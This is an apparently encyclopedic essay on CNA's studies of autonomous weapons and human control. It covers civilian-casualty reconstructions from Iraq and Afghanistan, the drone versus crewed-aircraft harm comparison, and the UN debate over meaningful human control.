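# CNA's studies of autonomous weapons, human control and civilian harm

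## CNA and the debate over autonomous weapons

CNA is a nonprofit research organization in Arlington, Virginia, whose analysts have advised the US Navy since the Second World War. Since 2017 some of them have studied autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Governments and campaigners have debated these weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Their main fear is that the weapons will kill civilians, and many of them think the remedy is to have a person make the final decision to fire. CNA's studies examine whether this prevents civilian deaths.

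Larry Lewis, the analyst behind most of this work, doubted that having a person make the decision to fire would reliably protect civilians. In *Redefining Human Control*, a paper that CNA (2018) published with the UN talks in mind, he recalled a 2017 UN meeting where an observer objected that an autonomous weapon could not tell when an apparent fighter was mentally ill. The objection assumes that a soldier could tell, but Lewis replied that US soldiers in Afghanistan had several times lawfully killed people who seemed to threaten them, and learned only later that the dead were mentally ill or impaired. Such cases show that human involvement does not guarantee that these mistakes are avoided. They do not show how often it prevents them, because casualty records leave out the times when soldiers held their fire.

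The question has practical importance in late 2026. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later its planners had an internal memo with near-term deadlines (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### A research center the Navy pays for

CNA's weapons studies came from its Center for Naval Analyses, which works for the Navy, the Marine Corps and other parts of the Defense Department. CNA's other half, the Institute for Public Research, works for civilian agencies on matters such as policing and public health. The center began in 1942 as a group of civilian scientists who helped the Navy fight German submarines. CNA as a whole has more than 500 analysts and places some of them with military commands around the world. According to CNA's own history, its analysts have worked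 close to the data from the start, often collecting it in person.

The Center for Naval Analyses is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a body outside the government that serves a particular department under a long-term contract. There were 42 FFRDCs in 2021, according to a CNA question-and-answer sheet. An FFRDC can see government data that ordinary contractors cannot. In return, it may not compete for other federal contracts, do most kinds of commercial work, or make or market products that the government uses, such as drones. Federal procurement rules stress the "objectivity and independence" of these centers, and CNA argues that its analysts can challenge current practice in ways that officers and civil servants may find difficult.

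The Navy funds CNA through its budget, requesting $41.2 million for fiscal 2020, up from $38.2 million the year before. *AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019) and *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) both cite that budget line. N81, a Navy staff office, sponsored *AI Safety*, and *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* was written for the Office of Naval Research.

According to CNA's *Civilian Harm Mitigation*, the organization's recommendations informed the Pentagon's action plan for reducing civilian harm. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that Hegseth polled the top commanders about the civilian-protection program in 2025, then cut it against the advice of senior officers.

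CNA's studies differ in whether they express the institution's view or only the author's. *Redefining Human Control* is an "occasional paper" with a notice that its opinions are the author's and not necessarily those of CNA or the Navy. Lewis (2018) repeated the notice five months later in *AI and Autonomy in War*. The 2021 study by Stumborg and colleagues is a "research memorandum", a series described as containing "the best opinion of CNA at the time of issue". *AI Safety* and Lewis and Ilachinski's (2022) *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* carry the same "best opinion" line, although both are occasional papers. The three later studies therefore express CNA's view as an institution, while the two from 2018, including the one that questions control at the trigger, express only Lewis's.

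The funding is probably least worrying where the studies describe mistakes by US forces. Those accounts embarrass the sponsor, and they draw on records that few outsiders see. Congress evidently thought the arrangement independent enough for such work, since for fiscal 2020 it required an FFRDC to assess how the Pentagon handles civilian casualties. RAND, another research organization that runs such centers, did the assessment with CNA. Lewis has also criticized the Pentagon in public. CNA's staff profile, *Larry Lewis*, quotes a December 2019 article in which he wrote that the Pentagon had "done little to act on promises" about the safety of AI.

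Because CNA's data comes from privileged access, outsiders often cannot check it. CNA restricts some of its AI reports to US officials with the right credentials. Sponsors also have a say in what the public sees. Stumborg and colleagues, for example, mention that theirs agreed to publication.

CNA's recommendations warrant more caution from readers than its case histories do. *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* set out to consider whether and how the United States should explore autonomous weapons, and it warned that declining to explore them would endanger "U.S. military dominance". Readers who do not share that goal have no reason to be persuaded by the warning. Lewis, who urges the UN talks to look beyond control at the trigger, is a former member of the US delegation to those talks. His past role does not count against his argument, but a reader can accept his casualty cases and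 still reject the policy he bases on them.

### The AI center and its founder

CNA set up its Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence in 2017, with Lewis as director, to support the "effective incorporation" of autonomy and AI in military operations. This mission presupposes that the military will use the technology, though CNA's statement of it also named unpredictable behavior and civilian casualties among the dangers.

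Lewis studied casualties before he turned to AI. A physical chemist by training, he spent a decade writing "lessons learned" studies of real operations for the Defense Department, including one on civilian casualties, written with Sarah Sewall for the generals in charge of the war in Afghanistan. From 2015 to 2017 he advised the State Department on civilian protection, and he was a primary author of the 2016 executive order on the subject. This career shaped his AI papers, in which he starts with things that went wrong when people were in charge and then asks what a machine would change.

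The center is now called the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. CNA (2025) describes its service more broadly, as helping government leaders plan, carry out and evaluate their use of AI in homeland as well as national security. Lewis leads CNA's program on civilian harm mitigation, according to Lawfare's *Larry Lewis*, which calls him the founder of the AI center but not its director. The listing for Lawfare's *Lessons for Civilian Harm Mitigation in Urban Warfare, from Gaza and Beyond* (2026) gives his title as principal research scientist.

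### Weapons, law and the targeting process

Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. UN guidance cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. For example, a soldier might send an armed drone to patrol a road, and the drone would fire on any tank it recognized, without anyone approving the shot.

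In AI-supported targeting, software helps to find, identify or rank targets, and a person approves the attack. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which uses AI to analyze the large volume of video from its drones. If such a program marks a truck as suspicious and an officer then orders a strike on it, the weapon is not autonomous. But the mark may have determined the outcome if the officer trusted it without checking. In *Redefining Human Control*, Lewis argued that software used early in the process can influence the use of force without being a weapon, and that a debate limited to weapons will miss this influence.

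International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to both kinds of attack. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) lists its main principles, and three of them matter most for civilians. Suppose an enemy rocket launcher stands in a yard beside an apartment block.

- **Distinction** means that attackers may aim at the launcher and its crew but not at the families next door.
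- **Proportionality** forbids the attack if the harm they expect to the families would be excessive compared with the military gain from destroying the launcher.
- **Precautions** are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare the families, such as confirming that the object really is a launcher, choosing a smaller bomb or waiting until the building is empty.

Lewis and Ilachinski criticize the debate over military AI for focusing on the duty not to attack civilians and neglecting the duty to take precautions. People ask whether AI would strike indiscriminately, but seldom whether it could warn a crew that someone has just walked into the target area.

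Lewis notes that only intentional acts or serious negligence count as war crimes, so an army can obey the law and still kill many civilians by mistake. He therefore treats compliance with IHL as a minimum and wants the UN talks to concentrate on preventing inadvertent engagements, which are mistaken attacks on civilians or friendly forces.

Firing comes near the end of what militaries call the targeting process. For the launcher, the process might start when a commander wants to stop rocket fire on a town. Staff officers plan how to do it and what forces to use. Analysts search for the launcher and watch the neighborhood to establish its pattern of life, a record of normal activity that helps them tell a delivery van from a threat. Planners estimate the danger to people nearby, and a commander approves the attack. A crew then makes the engagement decision, which CNA calls the "trigger pull,"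 and afterwards someone has to find out what the bomb hit.

Each of these steps involves human judgment and can also involve software. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argued that any analysis of human control should center on targeting practice. Lewis cited her work to support his own, broader view of control.

### Two phrases for human control

The UN debate takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. JURIST reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others kept a review conference from opening treaty negotiations in November 2026. Government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text that may or may not become binding.

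Many participants want the text to require "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and the International Committee of the Red Cross repeated the demand after the November conference. The phrase has no agreed definition. Horowitz and Scharre proposed one in three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure the attack is lawful; and proper design, testing and training keep the weapon under effective control. They wanted any definition to fit weapons already in use. A fighter pilot may have seconds to fire at an aircraft too distant to see, relying entirely on sensors and computers, and Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control. Other participants ask for more, and the strictest view, which Lewis set out to rebut, requires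 a person to pull the trigger or otherwise activate the weapon for each engagement.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and since revised, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but certain of them must pass a review by senior officials, which is meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that lead to unintended engagements. Stumborg and colleagues wrote in December 2021 that nobody had yet put forward a weapon that needed the review.

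The two phrases can lead to different conclusions about the same case, such as a warship under missile attack. The missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, so the captain sets the ship's defenses to automatic and they fire by themselves for the next few minutes. Under the US wording, the captain's decision to switch the system on against a known kind of threat in open water can be an appropriate level of judgment. It does not meet the strictest reading of meaningful human control, because no person chose the individual targets. It could pass Horowitz and Scharre's test, provided that the captain understood the system and the crew had trained with it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how demanding "meaningful" should be. The debate also continues inside the US military, where a monograph from the US Army War College (2026) urges the department to reframe its thinking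 about human involvement with these weapons.

Horowitz and Scharre also found a deeper division among supporters of meaningful human control. Some see it as a way to make sure that weapons comply with existing law. CNA's casualty records can test this position, because control that does not reduce unlawful or mistaken killing has not achieved its purpose. Others see it as a separate requirement, which an autonomous weapon could violate even while obeying every other rule of war. They argue that someone must answer for each death, or that weighing civilian lives is a moral act that no machine can perform. Casualty records cannot refute this view, since its supporters would object to the machine even if it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

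### The main studies

CNA's work on AI grew out of earlier research into civilian casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. Five studies carry most of the argument:

- March 2018: *Redefining Human Control* argues for human control across the whole targeting process.
- August 2018: *AI and Autonomy in War* examines common fears about military AI.
- September 2019: *AI Safety* gives the Navy a plan for managing the risks of its own AI.
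- December 2021: *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* sorts 565 questions about risk into 13 categories.
- February 2022: *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* looks for ways in which AI could protect civilians. A shorter companion, CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, traces more than 2,000 incidents to 12 pathways to harm.

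## Civilian casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, 2003 to 2013

CNA's method for studying civilian harm came out of research on friendly fire. In the 1991 Gulf War, US forces caused a significant share of their own casualties, and the Defense Department set up a program of joint tests to help its units fight together more safely. CNA analysts reconstructed the simulated friendly-fire incidents in these tests and looked for recurring causes. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, they did the same with real incidents, as Lewis and Ilachinski describe.

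To reconstruct an incident, the analysts combine investigation reports, press accounts and digital records from weapons and their data links. They often find that somebody knew a fact that would have stopped the attack. In March 2003, for example, two companies of US Marines were fighting near a bridge at Nasiriyah, in southern Iraq. One called for air support without knowing that the other had already crossed. The aircrew was told that no friendly forces were north of the bridge, and attacked at least eight times. When the Marines on the far side tried to retreat, the first company asked for them to be kept from recrossing. CNA (2018) reports that US fire killed at least ten Marines, and attributes 19 of the 109 US casualties in the invasion to friendly fire.

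One of the 2003 incidents harmed civilians as well as troops. The pilot had linked a threat report to the wrong location, a mistake CNA calls misassociation. Nobody had understood this cause before the reconstruction, and the analysts concluded from the case that their method would work for civilian harm too.

Military investigations usually cover a single incident and mainly aim to decide who was at fault. Lewis and Vavrichek (2016), in *Rethinking the Drone War*, nevertheless call them the best source available, because the investigators interview the US personnel involved. CNA also compares many incidents across units, which can reveal a cause that looked minor in any single incident.

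One weakness of the method is that it starts from attacks that went wrong. If poor radio contact turns up in most of them, it may be dangerous, or it may just be common in war. To tell which, analysts would also have to examine attacks that harmed no civilians, and Lewis and his co-authors describe no such comparison.

### Checkpoint and convoy shootings in Iraq

As an insurgency spread in Iraq, most civilian casualties caused by US forces came from what the military calls escalation of force. Soldiers at a checkpoint or in a convoy signal an approaching car to stop and fire if it keeps coming. The US-led headquarters began tracking these shootings in 2004 and recorded more than 500 civilian casualties from them in the first half of 2005. In one widely reported shooting, US soldiers fired on a car carrying the Italian journalist Giuliana Sgrena and her rescuers. In mid-2005 US forces changed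 their procedures, and casualties from these shootings fell significantly.

After this drop, CNA analyzed the data and found that soldiers had misread drivers' behavior and had tended to open fire from much farther away than self-defense required. Drivers often missed a soldier's wave in the dust. Some troops used green lasers as a warning, which drivers took as a signal to proceed. Cheap remedies could address these causes, such as road signs, rumble strips, or moving a checkpoint away from a blind curve to give everyone more time to react.

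The Iraqi case suggests that a military can reduce civilian casualties once it starts counting them. It is no evidence that CNA's analysis saved lives, because casualties fell before the analysis was done. Lewis and Vavrichek give much of the credit to Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, who got US forces to concentrate on the main causes. The lessons did not reach troops in Afghanistan, who had the same problems at their own checkpoints.

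### Misidentification in Afghanistan

In 2005, President Hamid Karzai asked the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, to reduce civilian casualties. Its commanders issued directives in 2007 and 2008, but the number of incidents kept rising. According to CNA, this was because the military had misunderstood the problem. It assumed that civilians were dying from collateral damage, because they were near a valid target. CNA's analysts examined the incidents and found that about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces came from misidentification, in which troops aimed at civilians they mistook for the enemy.

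In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw a group digging and moving rocks on the next ridge, near a spot fighters had used to attack them before. The soldiers had come under attack every day for a week. Nobody in the group wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one person seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The soldiers' commander approved an attack in self-defense. It killed a girl and wounded four others. The victims were aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

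In other cases US forces mistook farmers digging drainage ditches for fighters planting bombs, or assumed that everyone standing near a fighter was one too. Precision-guided weapons don't prevent such mistakes, because they hit the people they are aimed at, whoever those people are. A second look sometimes prevents them. Lewis and Ilachinski mention a helicopter crew that saw two people digging in a road and suspected a bomb. The crew flew around to see them from another side, saw that they were children and held its fire.

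The figure of one half is inexact. CNA applies it to casualties, while Lewis and Vavrichek write that misidentification caused the majority of incidents. Both can be true. Suppose that 60 of 100 incidents were misidentifications that hurt two people each, and the other 40 were collateral damage that hurt three each. Misidentification would account for 60 percent of the incidents but half of the 240 casualties. Neither work gives the numbers behind its claim.

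Military records also miss some of the harm. In July 2008 US aircraft attacked a group of people in Deh Bala district who were walking to a wedding in another village. A military spokesman denied that any civilians had been hurt, but local people found and identified the bodies, and a US inquiry later confirmed dozens of civilian casualties. In May 2009, in Farah province, US Marines called in air strikes on several compounds but judged it too dangerous to inspect them afterwards. Senior officers blamed the Taliban for the reported deaths until an investigation confirmed that the strikes had caused dozens of civilian casualties.

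The effect of these gaps on the estimate of one half is unclear. Troops who believe they have killed fighters have little reason to check, so the records probably leave out many misidentifications. But the records also leave out families who died unseen inside buildings, as in Farah, and some of those deaths were collateral damage.

### The Uruzgan strike of February 2010

Early on February 21, 2010, a US Special Forces team landed in western Uruzgan province with Afghan soldiers and police, planning a search operation after daybreak. While waiting, the team received intelligence that enemy forces were going to attack. The crew of a Predator drone then spotted two SUVs driving south toward the team and assumed that the passengers were fighters.

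The drone's crew watched the SUVs from an air base in Nevada. Imagery analysts in Florida, who were trained to interpret the drone's video, typed what they saw into a text chat. The crew and the team's headquarters in Kandahar could read the chat, but the team could not. The team relied on the crew, who had no training in interpreting imagery, to pass on what the analysts saw.

The crew followed the vehicles for about three and a half hours. The SUVs changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and were eventually about 12 kilometers from the team. A pickup truck joined them, and the crew counted it as hostile too, calling this "guilt by association". According to Lewis and Vavrichek, who draw on the Army's investigation, the crew's account gradually diverged from the analysts' account.

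| Imagery analysts' reports | Drone crew's version |
|---|---|
| Several children, described as "adolescents" | "Teenagers" who could be supporting fighters, later "military-aged males" |
| The vehicles appeared to be leaving the area | The vehicles might be moving to attack the team from the side |
| Three possible weapons among the vehicles | The analysts had seen two weapons in one particular vehicle, which they had not reported |

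After receiving further intelligence about a possible ambush, the team concluded that the convoy was an imminent threat and called for an air strike. The helicopter pilots had heard about weapons and men of military age, but not about children. They hit the vehicles with missiles and then fired rockets at individuals. When people ran out in brightly colored clothes, which in Afghanistan usually means women, the pilots stopped and radioed that there might be civilian casualties. Headquarters heard the message but waited for confirmation, and ISAF did not learn of the incident for many hours. CNA reports 23 civilian casualties.

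The word "children" could also have reached the team through the Kandahar headquarters, which had access to the chat. There was time to ask, because the convoy was miles and hours away. The team relied on US rules that allowed troops to act in self-defense against an "imminent" threat and did not define "imminent" as immediate. The Army's investigators found that there had been no urgent need to attack. They also recorded the crew's eagerness, including one member's doubt about the report of children and a remark that the truck "would make a beautiful target".

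Lewis and Vavrichek suggest letting the analysts speak to ground forces directly, so that the crew need not relay observations it is not trained to make. The geographer Derek Gregory blames the video. In *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (Geographical Imaginations, 2013), he argues that drone crews feel so close to the troops they protect that almost anything a nearby Afghan does looks hostile to them. He thinks new rules of engagement cannot solve this. The crew's remarks fit Gregory's account well, but with a direct line, the analysts would have told the ground commander about the children, whatever the crew felt.

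Investigators documented the Uruzgan incident unusually well, so it is good evidence of how a fact can get lost among people who each have part of the information. It cannot show how common such failures were. Lewis and Vavrichek chose it partly because they could use documents already approved for public release. CNA later cited the incident to argue that having a person pull the trigger is not enough to protect civilians.

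### New guidance and its measured effect

General Stanley McChrystal took command of ISAF soon after the Farah strikes and made protecting Afghan civilians a priority. His July 2009 directive told leaders to limit air strikes on homes. Planners began to establish the pattern of life in an area before an operation. They also placed snipers in advance, so that troops who came under fire would have less need to bomb a building. Where possible, soldiers checked in person what a strike had hit. CNA attributes much of the later improvement to doing more of the work before an operation, which left soldiers fewer decisions to make under pressure.

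CNA's analysts kept examining new incidents and found gaps in the guidance. Units had become more careful about compounds but still bombed gatherings of people in the open. Some strikes began in self-defense and continued after the danger had passed, without the approval required for an offensive attack. When a first strike failed to achieve its purpose, a second sometimes hit people who had rushed to help the wounded, because nobody had properly estimated who might now be nearby. ISAF issued further guidance on each problem. A later study of several hundred incidents led to more changes in early 2012, and the Army put the lessons into a handbook.

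Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within the first year and continued to fall. CNA also found no apparent reduction in mission effectiveness or increase in friendly casualties. These accounts do not include the data behind the 20 percent figure, which appears to describe the number of casualties, and that number depends partly on how much fighting there is.

For this reason CNA also uses the civilian harm rate, the number of strikes that harmed civilians divided by the total number of strikes. This rate can fall while civilian casualties rise. Suppose an air force carries out 200 strikes in one year and 20 of them harm civilians, a rate of 10 percent. The next year it carries out 500 strikes and 30 harm civilians, a rate of 6 percent. If each harmful strike hurts four people, casualties rise from 80 to 120, although the average strike harms fewer people.

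Lewis and Vavrichek criticize ISAF for announcing progress whenever its yearly casualty total fell, because the total can fall while the average operation becomes more harmful. If casualties drop by 10 percent while the number of operations drops by half, civilian casualties per operation rise by 80 percent. In Afghanistan this rate fell along with the total, at least where the analysts could measure it. The rate also depends on the terrain, the type of operation and whether the enemy hides among civilians, so it doesn't measure only how careful the forces were.

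CNA checked civilian casualty rates every month. In January 2011 its analysts saw them rising for several types of operation and warned ISAF, which quickly changed how it operated. Rates and casualties came back down. The US government later included this kind of monitoring in the 2016 executive order on civilian protection. The episode shows that commanders listened, but it is weaker evidence that the changes worked, because monthly figures vary and a bad month is often followed by a better one even if nobody does anything.

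After a few warning shots hurt civilians, a rule stopped forces in Afghanistan from using them. CNA found that civilian harm then rose overall, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways of getting a driver's attention before shooting to kill. The mistake is understandable, since the records include people hit by warning shots but usually leave out drivers who heard one and braked.

The new guidance very likely helped reduce civilian harm after 2009, but nobody can derive the size of its effect from what CNA has published. No comparable part of the force kept working under the old rules, and meanwhile the fighting moved to new places and the enemy changed its tactics. Still, the directives of 2007 and 2008 had failed, and harm fell only after the guidance began to address causes found in actual incidents. The true fall may also have been larger than the recorded one, because ISAF put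 more resources into tracking casualties in 2009 and so probably caught more of the harm than before.

Another problem is that CNA was judging changes it had recommended. CNA says it has "led or contributed to every US assessment" of efforts to reduce civilian harm, so no US assessment made without it exists for comparison. It was somewhat independent of the units whose strikes it studied, and it used information from civil society groups as well as military records. But Lewis and Vavrichek themselves call for independent reviews of drone strikes because every organization has blind spots, and that reason applies equally to CNA.

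### Drones and crewed aircraft

In 2013 Lewis finished a study for the Joint Staff, the body that supports the most senior US officers. The study compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Lewis found that a drone attack was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as an attack by a crewed aircraft. Among attacks that caused civilian casualties, the average number was about the same for drones and crewed aircraft. US officials had described drone strikes as "surgical". The military released a summary of the study and classified the rest.

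Many newspapers reported that drones killed ten times as many civilians as crewed aircraft did. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, pointed out on the academic blog Duck of Minerva that the finding concerned the likelihood that an attack would harm civilians, not the number of people harmed. The difference is large because drones accounted for only 5 or 6 percent of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan in that period. If 55 of 1,000 air attacks came from drones, and 10 percent of the drone attacks and 1 percent of the others harmed civilians, drones would cause five or six harmful incidents and crewed aircraft nine or ten.

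CNA's explanation starts with how US forces used drones. As in Uruzgan, the crew, the analysts and the ground force worked in different places under a complex command structure, and barriers between them kept information from those who needed it. Some drone operators and analysts lacked training in telling civilians from fighters, and they tended to know little about the area around a target. Crews used small weapons to limit collateral damage, but these sometimes failed to destroy the target at once, and other people might have arrived by the time of a second shot. CNA also argues that the drones' sharp cameras and precise weapons made commanders overconfident, so they accepted inadequate procedures.

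These causes are all plausible, and several appear in the Uruzgan record. But Lewis drew the list from drone strikes that had harmed civilians. To explain a difference between drones and crewed aircraft, he would need to show that the same faults were rarer in strikes by crewed aircraft, and the published accounts do not show this.

Readers of Duck of Minerva suggested instead that the two kinds of aircraft were doing different jobs. For instance, crewed aircraft might mostly have answered calls from troops already in a fight, while drones went after suspected militants. This could matter a lot if, to use invented figures, a strike in open terrain had a 1 percent chance of harming civilians and a strike on a compound had a 20 percent chance, whichever aircraft carried it out.

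| | Strikes in open terrain | Strikes on compounds | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 98% | 2% | 1.38% |
| Drones | 50% | 50% | 10.5% |

The rate for crewed aircraft is 0.98 × 1 percent plus 0.02 × 20 percent, or 1.38 percent, and the rate for drones is 0.5 × 1 percent plus 0.5 × 20 percent, or 10.5 percent. Drones therefore look 7.6 times as dangerous as crewed aircraft, although the two are equally safe on the same type of mission. If drones carried out about two-thirds of their strikes at compounds, the gap would reach the full factor of ten.

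The summary contains slight evidence against this explanation. In its example, about 95 percent of the harmful drone strikes happen at compounds, compared with 29 percent of the harmful strikes by crewed aircraft. A compound may hold a whole family, so one would expect each drone incident to hurt more people, but Lewis found about the same number for both. Smaller weapons could have offset the difference. Harm rates for each type of mission would settle most of the question, but if Lewis calculated them, they are in the classified part.

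Even if the mix of missions explains the whole gap, the study still refutes the claim that a precise weapon is enough to keep civilians safe. But it would no longer support CNA's list of faults or the hope that better training and communication would close the gap.

The comparison has other uncertainties. Geographical Imaginations asks how the study treated attacks in which a drone found the target and a crewed aircraft fired. The Uruzgan attack, which happened before the study period, was of this kind. If Lewis sorted attacks by the aircraft that fired, mistakes by drone crews would sometimes have counted against crewed aircraft, and the true risk from drones would be higher than he reported. Missing records may also have biased the comparison. Troops on the ground can sometimes inspect what a crewed aircraft has hit in support of them, whereas a drone may strike where there are no troops,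 though it can stay and film the aftermath.

Carpenter's main complaint was that secrecy kept outsiders from checking the data, the definition of a civilian or the reasoning about causes. She still considered the result credible, because the Pentagon had little reason to exaggerate civilian casualties. One reader replied that some people in the Air Force had strong reasons to make drones look worse than fighter jets. Carpenter wanted the military to publish the study and its methods even if the raw data stayed secret. In a later post, Duck of Minerva (2014) accepted the tenfold figure as dramatic proof that the way forces use a weapon matters more than the weapon itself. CNA, more cautiously, notes that the result was specific to its time and setting.

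Lewis's study does avoid some errors that other comparisons have made, because it compares attacks in a single war during a single year. Just Security, a law and policy site, criticized the analysts Zenko and Wolf for claiming that drones kill more civilians than pilots do. They had compared individual bombs in Iraq and Syria with whole drone strikes elsewhere, although one strike may involve many missiles, and had mixed different periods and sources.

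### Outside counts and the dispute over "surgical" strikes

Outside figures for drone strikes in Afghanistan are scarce. The UN mission there documented 15 civilians killed and seven injured by drones in the first half of 2013, less than 1 percent of all civilian casualties, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It had verified none in the first half of 2012. These figures do not contradict Lewis, because they cover later years and the casualty rate cannot be calculated without the number of strikes.

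Lewis and Vavrichek compare several counts of civilian deaths from US drone strikes in neighboring Pakistan from 2004 to 2013. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British media organization, counted at least 416. The New America Foundation, a US think tank, counted at least 258, plus 198 people whose status it did not know. Pakistan's government told a UN investigator that it had confirmed at least 400 and thought another 200 probable. US officials gave far lower figures. In 2013 Senator Dianne Feinstein said that civilian casualties from drones had typically been in the single digits each year. CNA concluded that the available data pointed to higher numbers than official statements suggested.

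To make the New America figure comparable, Lewis and Vavrichek added the 198 unknowns to the civilians, for a total of 456. They cite the IHL rule that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but that rule is meant to protect people from attack, not to establish who the dead were. Some of the 198 were probably militants, so the adjusted figure may be too high. The Pakistani government, however, considered its own count too low, because investigators had trouble reaching the areas where the strikes took place.

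The Pakistani data can also be used to estimate the secret Afghan rates roughly. By the Bureau's count, about 20 percent of strikes in Pakistan killed civilians. The share fell from 64 percent before 2008 to about 13 percent from 2010 on. Lewis and Vavrichek write that the rates for drones in Afghanistan were significantly lower than those in Pakistan. If the drone rate in Afghanistan was below 20 percent, and the rate for crewed aircraft was a tenth of that, crewed aircraft harmed civilians in fewer than 2 percent of their attacks.

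The strongest public challenge to Lewis's view came from a task force of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. It wrote that the criticism of drones for causing excessive civilian casualties "has little basis in fact", citing their precise weapons and ability to watch a target for a long time. Lewis and Vavrichek replied that these advantages are real, but that the task force had left out training, tactics and how information travels, and that official data from Afghanistan contradicted it. They thought the causes they had found could be corrected, so they did not conclude that drones are inherently worse. Their best evidence was still the classified study, which readers could not examine.

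Lewis and Vavrichek also offered a comparison from Yemen that anyone can check. In the Bureau's data up to August 2014, 19 of 69 confirmed drone strikes (27.5 percent) killed civilians, compared with 8 of 107 other operations (7.5 percent). The gap is again large, though closer to fourfold than tenfold, and they call it tentative. The "other" group includes operations that the Bureau could not classify, some of which may have been drone strikes. Reporters probably also looked harder at strikes that were said to have killed civilians, which made them more likely to establish that a drone was responsible. That alone would raise the rate for confirmed drone strikes.

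## Control across the whole targeting process (Redefining Human Control, 2018)

In March 2018 Lewis applied the casualty research to autonomous weapons. Delegates to the UN talks had discussed these weapons for four years, and he thought they had relied too much on theory and put too much faith in the final decision to fire. CNA's *Redefining Human Control* starts instead from mistakes that people made in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its argument has four steps:

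1. People make mistakes when they decide to fire, so a person at the trigger does not guarantee that civilians are safe.
2. In Afghanistan these mistakes became less common after commanders moved important decisions earlier, to a time when troops were under less pressure.
3. People therefore control the use of force throughout the targeting process, and anyone asking whether their control is adequate should examine the whole process.
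4. The purpose of control is to prevent inadvertent engagements, so states should judge autonomous weapons by how often these happen.

Lewis retells the Kunar and Uruzgan attacks, and adds others, to show that people make mistakes when deciding to fire. In one of these, in February 2010, a bomb hit an Afghan army vehicle and gunmen opened fire from a nearby compound. Minutes later, US snipers saw a man climb out of a ditch with what looked like a weapon, and killed him. Afghan police stationed with the snipers realized he was a local farmer.

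Near Basra in March 2003, two US pilots noticed something orange on a convoy and thought it might be the panels that mark friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, who said that no friendly forces were near. The pilots decided that the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four. They had questioned what they saw and asked about it, as one would want from a person at the trigger, but the controller gave them the wrong answer. The case therefore supports Lewis's point about the wider process better than his point about judgment at the trigger.

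Lewis also cites the share of US casualties in the 2003 invasion that came from friendly fire, 19 of 109, or 17 percent. This share depends on how many casualties the enemy caused, so it is not an error rate. If Iraqi forces had caused 900 US casualties instead of 90, the same 19 friendly-fire casualties would have been 2 percent of the total.

The claim that earlier decisions reduce mistakes is based on the fall in civilian harm in Afghanistan after 2009, but nobody knows how much of that fall the new guidance caused. Soldiers there also still made the final decision to fire, which limits what Lewis can conclude about weapons that would fire without a human making that decision.

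### Three accounts of where control lies

Lewis compares three ways of describing human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross divides it into stages in the life of a weapon. People can exercise control when they design and test the weapon, when a commander decides to activate it, and when it selects and attacks targets. The Red Cross told Lewis that people would probably still need some control at the last stage, for example by pulling the trigger or being able to call off an attack.

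Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, looks at how NATO staffs plan attacks. For *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* she attended targeting courses and exercises and talked to more than fifty practitioners. She describes a cycle of six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and limits.
2. Staff study the enemy, propose targets, check the intelligence and the law, and draw up a list in order of priority.
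3. Specialists choose a suitable weapon or other means for each target and estimate the collateral damage.
4. The commander approves the targets and assigns them to units.
5. The units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Staff assess the results, which inform the next round.

In a planned NATO attack, most target selection happens in the second phase of the targeting process, long before a crew takes off, and nobody fires a weapon until the fifth. One Pentagon intelligence specialist told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of the targeting work. Participants in the UN debate, however, usually treat target selection as something a weapon does.

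US military doctrine describes control as planning, direction, prioritization, synchronization, integration and deconfliction (keeping friendly forces out of each other's way). The services disagree about who should perform these functions. Some Army publications favor the lowest tactical unit, while the Air Force prefers to centralize control. Lewis reports that recent operations worked best when a brigade or battalion had control and higher headquarters supported it.

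| | Red Cross | Ekelhof | US doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides control by | Stages in a weapon's life | Phases of an operation | Functions of command |
| Includes design and testing | Yes | No | No |
| Includes choosing targets in advance | Only through the decision to activate | Yes, in detail | Yes, through planning and prioritization |
| Requires a person at the last step | Probably | Not settled | Not settled |

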